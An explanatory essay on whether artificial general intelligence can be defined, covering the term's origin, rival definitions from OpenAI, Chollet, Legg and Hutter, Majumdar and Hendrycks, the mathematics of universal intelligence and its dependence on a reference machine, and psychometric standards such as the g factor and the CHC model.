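# Can artificial general intelligence be defined, or only measured by agreed tests?

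## What is meant by AGI, and what would count as defining it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of tasks, usually with human ability as the point of comparison. It contrasts with narrow AI, which handles one kind of task, such as translation or chess. Companies including OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China say AGI is their goal. Researchers disagree about exactly what the term means, and some doubt that it can have an exact meaning.

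In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review by the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field. Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the press briefing (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Nobody can check such a claim without knowing which property the speaker has in mind. The science journalist George Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI had arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lacked essential faculties.

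### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, though the phrase did not catch on at the time. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, was writing about how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might upset the military balance between states. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could serve in "any phase of operations where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed" (quoted in Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*).

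The term came up again independently a few years later. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, a former employee who is now at Google DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". (Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001.) Goertzel objected to the existing term "strong AI" because it implied that everyone else's systems were weak, and because the philosopher John Searle had already given it another sense, concerning whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He liked that the new term echoed the g factor, a statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different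 mental tests. He acknowledged, however, that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, presented the term as a name for a body of work that had none. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes it as a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, by researchers who thought their colleagues had lost sight of the original aim of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as "a pejorative" for everybody else's research. Both accounts appear in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* The people who adopted the name did not claim to have defined it. Wang and Goertzel, in *Introduction*, the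 opening chapter of a volume on the theory of AGI, treat the precise definition as part of what the field has to study. The field's members shared a conviction that bundling special-purpose programs together could not produce general intelligence.

AGI began as the name of a research programme, and people only later treated it as a threshold that a machine might cross. Early descriptions included physical work, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mitchell says that when robots proved bad at handling objects, the common definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. In another way the term has become more demanding, since many people now use it for machines far better than humans. But generality, the breadth of tasks a system can handle or learn, is separate from how well it does any one of them. A pocket calculator,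 in Musser's example, is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

### The main kinds of definition

Many definitions take human cognition as the standard. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues require that an AI "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues list ten human faculties that an AGI should be able to match, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition.

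OpenAI's charter instead gives an economic definition of AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Outsiders probably quote this wording most, but the company has not kept to it. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit humanity but does not define the term.

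François Chollet, a French computer scientist, argued in 2019 for measuring how a system learns. He defined its intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the new tasks differ from the old. These factors matter because a designer can get a high score on almost any single task by giving the system enough built-in knowledge or practice. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had proposed a broader definition in 2007, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

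Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort such proposals along two axes. The first is whether the AI can *do* tasks or can *learn* to do them. The second is scope: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The charter falls under "do" with the narrowest scope. Legg and Hutter's proposal falls under "do" with the widest scope, and Chollet's falls under "learn".

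Suppose a company sells a model that drafts contracts, reconciles accounts and answers customers better than most people paid to do this work, and that runs for days without supervision. However, the model loses what it has learned when a session ends, so a clerk who corrects a mistake in one session has to correct it again in the next.

Under the charter's definition, this model has a good claim to be AGI if office work and similar work make up most economically valuable work. Someone who also counts nursing and building may conclude that it falls short, and the charter has no rule for which work to count. The model fails under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues because it forgets Monday's correction, which any well-educated adult would remember. It would also fail for Burnell and colleagues, who regard a score below the human median on even one faculty as a significant weakness.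 Chollet's definition doesn't settle the matter, because the model's office record is poor evidence of how efficiently it learns. A tester would have to give it unfamiliar tasks and see how much practice it needed, and it might learn a new game in minutes but forget it overnight. Legg and Hutter's definition gives a degree of intelligence, which is lower to the extent that success in some environments depends on long memory. Somebody would still have to choose the degree at which "AGI" begins.

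Everyone in this example agrees about what the model does. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) ran a similar exercise on a real argument, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on a human cognitive profile, learning efficiency or graded levels of ability, and he could not judge it under the economic definition without data on whether AI had replaced workers. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, so the exercise illustrates the problem more than it measures it, but the differences between the results do not depend on fine judgements.

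Defining AGI as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what help or effort the comparison allows. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects to "human-level intelligence" on similar grounds, because people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no standard list of tasks or agreed way of combining the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences in definition.

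### What a definition is supposed to do

People also expect different things of a definition, and the same words can serve more than one purpose.

Some definitions report usage, as a dictionary does. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, an entry from the engineers' professional association, explains how the term contrasts with narrow AI and when it came into common use. Such a report is wrong if people do not use the word that way. Other definitions are stipulations, which announce how the speaker will use a word, as the charter does with "by which we mean". A stipulation cannot be false, but it can be inconvenient, or can seem chosen to suit whoever made it.

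A more ambitious kind of definition states what a thing really is. Chemists who identified water as H₂O discovered what water is, rather than reporting how people used the word or proposing a new use for it. If intelligence has such a nature, research could uncover it and show that people had been wrong about whether particular things were intelligent. Wang and Goertzel describe Hutter's mathematical work as an attempt "to capture the essence of intelligence", which is an aim of this kind.

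An operational definition defines a concept by the procedure used to measure it. The classic example in AI is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. Turing set aside the question of whether machines can think and asked whether a judge, conversing in writing, could tell a machine from a person. If a test is taken strictly as an operational definition of AGI, any system that passes is AGI, and it makes no sense to say that a system passed without being AGI. Most people who build tests want to allow for that possibility, so they treat a pass only as evidence of AGI.

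Aguilera Briones complains that most definitions of AGI are stipulations phrased as descriptions. If he is right, much of the argument about what AGI "really" means is misdirected, because no experiment on a machine can refute a decision about how to use a word, although one can still ask whether the decision was a good one.

### Standards for a good working definition

The usual standards for judging such a decision come from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In 1950, while trying to put probability theory on a firm footing, he described the task of replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. He required the replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful (for Carnap, useful in stating general laws) and simple. He considered simplicity the least important, and he did not require close similarity. *Working Definition*, part of an online work on the theory of intelligence,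 reprints the passage in which he writes that "considerable differences are permitted".

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, applied these requirements to AI in his 2019 paper *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*. He separates a dictionary definition, which summarises common usage, from a working definition, which specifies a desired usage and sets a goal for research. He argues that a dictionary definition of AI is easy to give (it is whatever AI researchers have been doing) but would lead a research project into chaos.

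To be similar to common usage, a working definition of intelligence has to include ordinary human beings. It should not rule out animals, machines or extraterrestrials in advance, and it should exclude a program that merely sorts lists. To be exact, it must not rely on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking", and if intelligence comes in degrees, it should help people determine the degree. Wang cautions that even a formal definition needs interpretation when someone applies it, and rival interpretations can bring back the vagueness. To be fruitful, a definition should help builders decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to leave out. Wang values simplicity mainly because simple concepts are easier to use. He proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources".

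The requirements conflict with one another. "Human-level" stays close to common usage but is inexact, while a formula over all computable environments is exact but remote from what most people mean by intelligence. Wang concedes that the weights given to the requirements are subjective. Carnap's list is therefore more useful for showing what a definition gives up than for choosing the best one, and authors have reached different results with it. Chen (2026) used the same four criteria to examine six definitions, including IQ testing and learning efficiency, and argued that existing definitions are too centred on humans for a fair comparison of people and machines. Wang, by contrast, had held that a definition must respect the concept's human origin up to a point.

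How useful a definition is also depends on its purpose. Aguilera Briones wants a definition that lets independent judges settle whether a given system qualifies. He points out that a forecaster would want one tied to measurable trends, and that someone worried about danger would accept false alarms to get an early warning. The charter's definition earns a middling mark on each of his five criteria, which cover testability, breadth, autonomy, the standard of comparison and stability over time.

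A working definition can meet all four of Carnap's requirements and still need replacement in ten years, because permanence is not one of them. Much of the dispute over AGI is about whether a fixed definition is possible, one that nobody has to revise as machines, people or tests change.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* compares benchmarks to student exams. In the original ARC-AGI benchmark, which Chollet released in 2019, a system sees a few example grids of coloured squares and must work out the pattern and produce the grid that completes a new case.

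A benchmark becomes saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. If five models all score between 97 and 99 per cent, for example, the differences may come from chance or from faulty questions. Whether saturation shows anything more about those systems depends on what the benchmark measured.

Interpreting a raw score also requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same test. Burnell and colleagues propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine. The machine's result is then the percentage of those people whom it outperforms. This percentage depends heavily on the group chosen. For example, a model that beats 60 per cent of such adults at legal reasoning might beat very few lawyers.

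Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says ARC-AGI lacks it: "There's nothing about ARC that's general." A test can also lose validity after its release if its questions end up in models' training data, so Burnell and colleagues want testers to keep the questions private. They also question what exactly is being tested, because a model runs inside a harness, the software that controls what it sees, remembers and can use. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model. They compare crediting the model with that improvement to concluding that a person has become more intelligent after being handed a calculator.

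### Three answers

Some researchers hold that AGI can be defined. Hendrycks and colleagues titled their paper "A Definition of AGI", and Legg and Hutter offered a formula for intelligence itself. They see the existing confusion as a reason to be more precise.

Others hold that AGI can only be measured, by tests that the field agrees on for a time and then replaces. Wang grants that in other sciences many concepts got good definitions only after research had matured, which supports their position. But he does not think this excuses researchers from defining AGI, because anyone who chooses a goal or an evaluation standard has already adopted a working definition, whether carefully or not. Defenders of measurement therefore need to explain how a community can choose good tests without first agreeing on what they test for.

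The remaining answer is to drop the term. The psychologist Alison Gopnik says there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast but plan badly. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to outdo people at every important task they perform and could also take on tasks beyond human ability. They want a goal toward which progress can be measured, and speed of learning seems easier to measure than success at an ever-growing list of tasks. But someone still has to decide which tasks are important, as the charter tried to do with "economically valuable work".

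## Can general intelligence be defined by a formula?

One way to avoid deciding which tasks are important is to count every task. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a formula that attempts this in *Universal Intelligence*. They noted that people once regarded arithmetic and memory as hallmarks of intelligence, until machines made both trivial, and they expected the everyday concept to keep changing. They therefore looked for principles "unlikely to alter over time" that would apply to people, dogs and computer programs. They condensed experts' definitions of human intelligence into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expressed each part of that definition mathematically. If they succeeded, general intelligence has a fixed definition, and "AGI" could mark a point on their scale.

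### Universal intelligence

In each turn of this scheme, an agent acts and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, but it must learn from experience what earns it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

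The formula for an agent's universal intelligence, Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in light of everything that has happened so far. How the agent works inside does not matter.
- μ (mu) is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these.
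- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string can produce it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

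The weights must be unequal, because equal weights on infinitely many environments could not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58. An agent that expects simple patterns will tend to score well.

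*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Intelligence tests do treat 10 as the correct answer, but this does not establish that success in simple worlds should count for more than success in complicated ones, such as human societies.

The formula gives sensible rankings in easy cases. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and the machine is useless in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation outranks Deep Blue. A human's rank is less clear. Legg and Hutter suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in information from the human senses. A scale on which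 ordinary people might do badly departs considerably from the common usage of "intelligence", even by Carnap's tolerant standard.

### Dependence on the reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. With a translator program, one such machine can run programs written for another, so switching machines raises K by at most the translator's length. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a string millions of bits long, but it can matter a great deal when K sets the weights in a sum.

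Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game and a maze, and their complexities on machine U are 3 and 5 bits. (Real environments would need much longer programs.) The coin game then has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, and the maze 2^(−5), or 1/32. Agent A collects the full reward of 1 in the coin game and nothing in the maze. Agent B collects 0.5 in the coin game and 1 in the maze. On machine V, whose language suits mazes, the coin game has a complexity of 5 bits and the maze 3.

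| Reference machine | Weight of coin game | Weight of maze | Agent A's score | Agent B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1/8 | 1/32 | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| V | 1/32 | 1/8 | 0.031 | 0.141 |

Agent A is more intelligent than agent B on U but less intelligent on V, even though the agents are the same and the machines differ by only two bits on each environment. The choice of a unit of length is also arbitrary, but switching from metres to feet never changes which of two planks is longer.

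Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter that gets the highest possible score on Υ if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine.

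Leike and Hutter designed an environment in which an agent that makes AIXI's opening move gets no reward from then on, while an agent that makes any other opening move gets the full reward forever. (They discount later rewards instead of capping the total, so endless reward still gives a finite score.) They then chose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent with a different opening move scores close to 1, which is an extreme case of the reversal in the table.

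A similar construction can favour any agent that a computer can run. The environment behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, but gives no reward after the agent first departs from it. On a suitable machine, even the policy of doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense is "entirely subjective".

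Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the equations he needed to solve had no solution. Another possible rule is to admit only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine, but somebody would have to choose the standard machine, and the limit on length would have to be strict. One of the bad machines makes AIXI stick to a given policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small fraction of the maximum. If that fraction is a thousandth, the bad machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary one.

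Universal intelligence is therefore a family of definitions, one for each reference machine. A committee could fix the definition by publishing one machine and keeping to it, but some of the resulting rankings might reflect only the committee's choice.

### Uncomputability

Nobody could calculate an agent's exact score even after fixing the machine. Finding K for an environment would require checking whether any shorter program does the same job. Some of the candidates run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do, so one may keep finding shorter programs without being able to know, in general, whether a still shorter one exists.

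Legg and Hutter regard this as a problem for people who build tests, and they defend the definition by comparing it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that a program could use to compress it. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, so people apply a finite set of statistical tests. If those tests defined randomness, a perfectly regular sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. The same objection applies to any strict operational definition of AGI, because a developer could build a narrow system to pass the chosen test.

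A practical version of universal intelligence would test an agent on a sample of environments and replace K with a computable measure of complexity that takes running time into account. Hernández-Orallo had already built a similar test for letter sequences, the C-Test. It gives the sequence "a, d, g, j" (next letter: m) a complexity of 9 and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter: g) a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter consider the C-Test's main weakness to be that it does not involve acting on an environment.

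Anyone who builds a fuller test has to choose the sample, how to treat running time, and the machine. The formula defines the score the test should approximate, but they cannot check how close the test comes because nobody knows the true score of any real system.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Legg and Hutter judge an agent only by its results, so they would call a system intelligent even if it looked up its answers in an impossibly large table. They also exclude efficiency from intelligence, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

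In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) takes nearly the opposite view. He describes a program that stores past situations and repeats the response that worked in the most similar one. The program could master any video game for which unlimited practice can be generated, but it would hardly generalise.

François Chollet's definition of intelligence, in "On the Measure of Intelligence", discounts skill that depends on very large amounts of practice. His example is OpenAI Five, a system that trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

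The two views overlap to some extent. A slow learner misses rewards while it is learning, so it also loses points on Legg and Hutter's measure. But only Chollet makes the efficiency of learning the whole of intelligence. For each task, his formula considers the courses of training, or curricula, that bring a system up to a required level of skill. It uses three quantities, each relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

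- Priors are the part of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Information that it fails to absorb counts again when it comes round again.
- Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that someone could not get from the system's starting state and the simplest program that does best in training.

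Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. A learner is shown −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points, but it fails if the next point, −0.1, is also "true". A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. Generalisation difficulty is zero if the shortest rule that fits the training points also works in the test.

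In simplified form, a system's intelligence on a task is

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems learn a game to the same standard, and for both the generalisation difficulty is 0.6 and the priors are 0.2. The first learns from a single pass through the training material, which gives it 0.2 of experience and a score of 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5. The second learns nothing until it has gone through the same material five times, which gives it 1.0 of experience and a score of 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5. The first system is therefore three times as intelligent with respect to this game, although both play it equally well.

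Chollet's full formula weights the result for each curriculum by its probability, multiplies by the task's value and the required skill level, and averages over a scope of tasks. To get a number, someone must first choose the reference machine, the forms that situations and responses can take, the tasks in the scope, the skill level that counts as solving each task, the value of solving it, and the probabilities of the curricula. Chollet calls the skill thresholds and the values subjective. He does not claim that his definition is the "one true" definition, and he thinks an absolute scale of intelligence is a mistake. Human intelligence, which he compares to physical fitness, is broad only within limits, and he argues that researchers should measure machines against human abilities on tasks that matter to humans.

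Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, finds the mathematics unconvincing. Generalisation difficulty is a ratio of two program lengths, and that ratio can change greatly with the programming language. If the lengths are 1 and 100 bits, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that requires every program to begin with a million bits of padding, the lengths are 1,000,001 and 1,000,100 bits, and the difficulty is almost 1.

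Gurevich also points out that no computable method can even estimate these lengths to within a fixed margin of error. He accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence is only that, and thinks Chollet's approach does not really need the formula. When Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion, Valiant wanted to know what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to.

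Chollet's practical answer was the ARC puzzles, which are designed to assume only knowledge that people are born with or learn very early, such as that the world contains distinct objects. Aguilera Briones warns that the puzzles may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some critics argue that general intelligence is impossible in principle because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, any two optimisation methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem is weighted equally. A parallel result holds for learning. Suppose a predictor has seen a million zeros and must guess the next digit. If every binary sequence is equally likely, half of those that begin this way continue with a zero and half with a one, so a rule of expecting more of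 the same does no better than a rule of expecting a change.

The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions. Data favours one prediction over another only if the learner assumes that some worlds are more likely than others, so any learner that is good in general must be poor in some conceivable worlds. Chollet considers the human mind's innate assumptions the source of its ability to learn.

The theorem allows one system to outperform another on every problem that anyone will ever meet, as long as the other does better on problems that nobody meets. Most of the sequences in the example have no pattern, and nobody needs to predict them. Chollet observes that the universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment.

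Legg and Hutter reply that the no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to universal intelligence, because they do not weight environments equally. They are right, but the weights come from the reference machine, and Leike and Hutter showed how much the measure depends on the choice of machine. Legg and Hutter avoid the theorem by making an assumption about which environments matter, and the theorem suggests that they would need one.

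### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Angshul Majumdar builds this dependence into the definition in *The Relativity of AGI*. Under this definition, an agent can be AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as computing power, time and practice. The agent must satisfy nine axioms, most of which have a numerical threshold or a tolerated rate of failure.

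| Axiom | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Perform competently on nearly all tasks drawn from the distribution |
| Adaptivity | Become competent at a new task after limited practice |
| Transfer | Do better on new tasks after experience with others |
| Compositionality | Combine tasks it can already do, without an explosion in the resources needed |
| Robustness | Lose little performance when tasks change in specified ways |
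| Autonomy | Pursue high-level goals without reprogramming for each task |
| Tool use | Do better with tools than without them |
| Calibration | Report a level of confidence that matches its rate of success |
| Constraint adherence | Seldom break given rules, such as safety rules |

Oddly, an agent that already scored perfectly without tools would fail the list's tool-use axiom, because tools could not improve its score.

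Majumdar's relativity theorem states that the same agent can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof compares two distributions, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. Few people would accept a single task as a measure of generality, so the proof is less impressive than the theorem sounds. The theorem is still plausible in realistic cases. The contract-drafting model described earlier, for example, might pass or fail the breadth axiom depending on the share of nursing tasks in the distribution.

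Majumdar also argues that AGI is fragile because "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy it, but the theorem does not establish this. Suppose the breadth axiom tolerates failure on 5 per cent of tasks and the agent fails on 1 per cent. Moving 10 per cent of the probability to a task the agent cannot do raises its failure rate to about 11 per cent, so it no longer qualifies as AGI. However, no shift of less than 4 percentage points could disqualify it.

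The proof assumes a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate. Majumdar's theorem on robustness has a similar gap. It states that the robustness axiom fails if some permitted change harms the agent's performance on any noticeable share of tasks, but its proof works only if the axiom tolerates no such cases.

Rice's theorem of 1953 states that no program can examine the code of any given program and always determine correctly whether that program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or all lack it. Majumdar applies this to the property of being AGI and concludes that it is undecidable, meaning that no computable procedure can certify AGI without error. An AI that planned to improve itself by checking whether each new version was AGI would therefore have no infallible way to check.

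However, Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. If the number of tasks is finite and each run has a time limit, a tester could in principle run an agent on every task and work out the answer. Even where the theorem applies, it rules out only a method that is right about every possible agent. A tester can still estimate how often a particular agent fails by trying it on a random sample of tasks.

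General intelligence could still have a fixed definition despite these results. A property can be well defined but impossible to certify. For example, any given program either stops eventually or runs forever, but no general method determines which for every program. Scientific concepts also commonly depend on parameters. Water's boiling point depends on pressure, but chemists use the same concept of a boiling point at any altitude. Similarly, Majumdar's nine axioms are a definition with parameters, and they could stay the same while the tasks changed.

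The argument does support Majumdar's complaint that sweeping claims of AGI are "not false but undefined" until someone states the tasks, the scoring and the budget. Huang's announcement that AGI had arrived is open to this complaint.

The comparison with boiling points also has a limit. Chemists can adopt a standard pressure by convention because they know how to convert results from one pressure to another, but nobody knows how to convert a score on office work into a score on nursing. The meaning of "AGI" therefore depends largely on the choice of tasks, and people who accept the same nine axioms could still disagree about every actual system.

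### A definition based on prediction

Some researchers still hope for a definition that will settle the matter. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, believes the debate over how intelligent AI agents are "can finally come to an end". Chen wants "intelligent" to mean the same thing whether people are comparing two AI agents or two human beings. This rules out definitions whose key terms change meaning between the two cases, such as "memory", since an engineer can add memory to a computer but not to a person.

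Chen examines six kinds of definition of intelligence and judges the ability to predict the best of them, but finds that it does not adequately explain how predictions lead to useful behaviour, such as taking an umbrella when one expects rain. Chen's "Extended Predictive Hypothesis" therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions ("gainability"). Chen also distinguishes spontaneous predictions from reactive ones, and uses the combined account to explain creativity, learning and planning.

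A definition based on prediction and benefit is closer to everyday thinking about intelligence than a sum over all computable environments, but it requires similar choices. A weather model may predict storms better than any person, while a nurse predicts better which patients will get worse overnight. To compare them, someone has to decide which predictions count and how much. Benefit is harder to compare. A person who predicts well may gain money or safety, but it is unclear what a chatbot gains from a correct prediction unless somebody specifies a reward for it, as Legg and Hutter do.

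Chen also recounts Carnap's finding that scholars who seemed to offer rival definitions of probability were often talking about different things. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, and others meant how often an event happens in the long run. Carnap held that no broader concept covered both. Intelligence may be a similar case. A giant look-up table that succeeded in every environment would score very high on universal intelligence but close to zero on skill-acquisition efficiency, since it would have nothing left to learn. Legg, Hutter and Chollet could agree about what the table can do, and both formulas could describe something real.

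## Can human abilities supply a fixed standard?

Legg and Hutter, Chollet and Majumdar all leave somebody to choose what counts, by picking either a reference machine or a set of tasks. Psychologists may already have made much of this choice. For more than a century they have tested people's vocabulary, memory, reasoning and reaction times and studied how the scores correlate. If their results show which abilities make up human intelligence, AGI could mean a machine that has those abilities at a human level, without anyone having to invent a list.

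### The g factor and the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than not to be above average at puzzles and mental arithmetic. Spearman proposed that a single factor, g, explains this pattern.

One common way to calculate g is to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among people. With ten tests, this sum would capture about a tenth of the variation if the scores were uncorrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated. Krakauer reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) that the figure for humans is typically 40 to 60 per cent. He adds that independently built test batteries produce g factors that correlate above 0.95, and that g predicts success in education and at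 work.

Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the correlations would appear without any such energy if each test drew on a sample of many small mental processes, because any two tests would then share some. More recent accounts propose that abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up. Reading, for example, teaches new words, which make reading easier. If these critics are right, g resembles a stock-market index, which summarises the movements of many shares but does not cause them.

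On any of these accounts, g describes differences among people. If everyone had an ability to the same degree, it would contribute nothing to g, however necessary it was. A checklist for machines therefore needs the separate abilities as well as g. In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll surveyed decades of statistical studies of test scores and arranged human abilities in three layers. Other psychologists merged his scheme with one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated reasoning about unfamiliar problems from acquired knowledge.

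The resulting Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model has g at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and narrow abilities such as scanning a maze for a way through at the base. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarises a version with 16 broad abilities, including smell and touch, and more than 80 narrow ones. Almost all major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the model, at least implicitly.

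### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues, including Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the CHC model, turned it into a test for machines in October 2025. They chose ten abilities that a well-educated adult has, gave each 10 per cent of the total score, and defined 100 per cent as AGI. They left out physical abilities such as touch and motor skill because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs.

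| Ability | Examples of what the AI has to do | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a manual; write an essay | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern; plan a trip | 0% | 7% |
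| Working memory | Reverse a list; answer questions about a long film | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot the odd one out; rotate a shape mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
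| Speed | Copy a passage; react quickly to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability divides into narrower ones, each with its own share of the marks. In science, for example, an AI earns 1 per cent for a top grade in physics, chemistry or biology on the Advanced Placement exams, which American students take at secondary school. It earns 2 per cent for top grades in two of these subjects, and a top grade in the third adds nothing. A top grade often puts a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who sit the exam.

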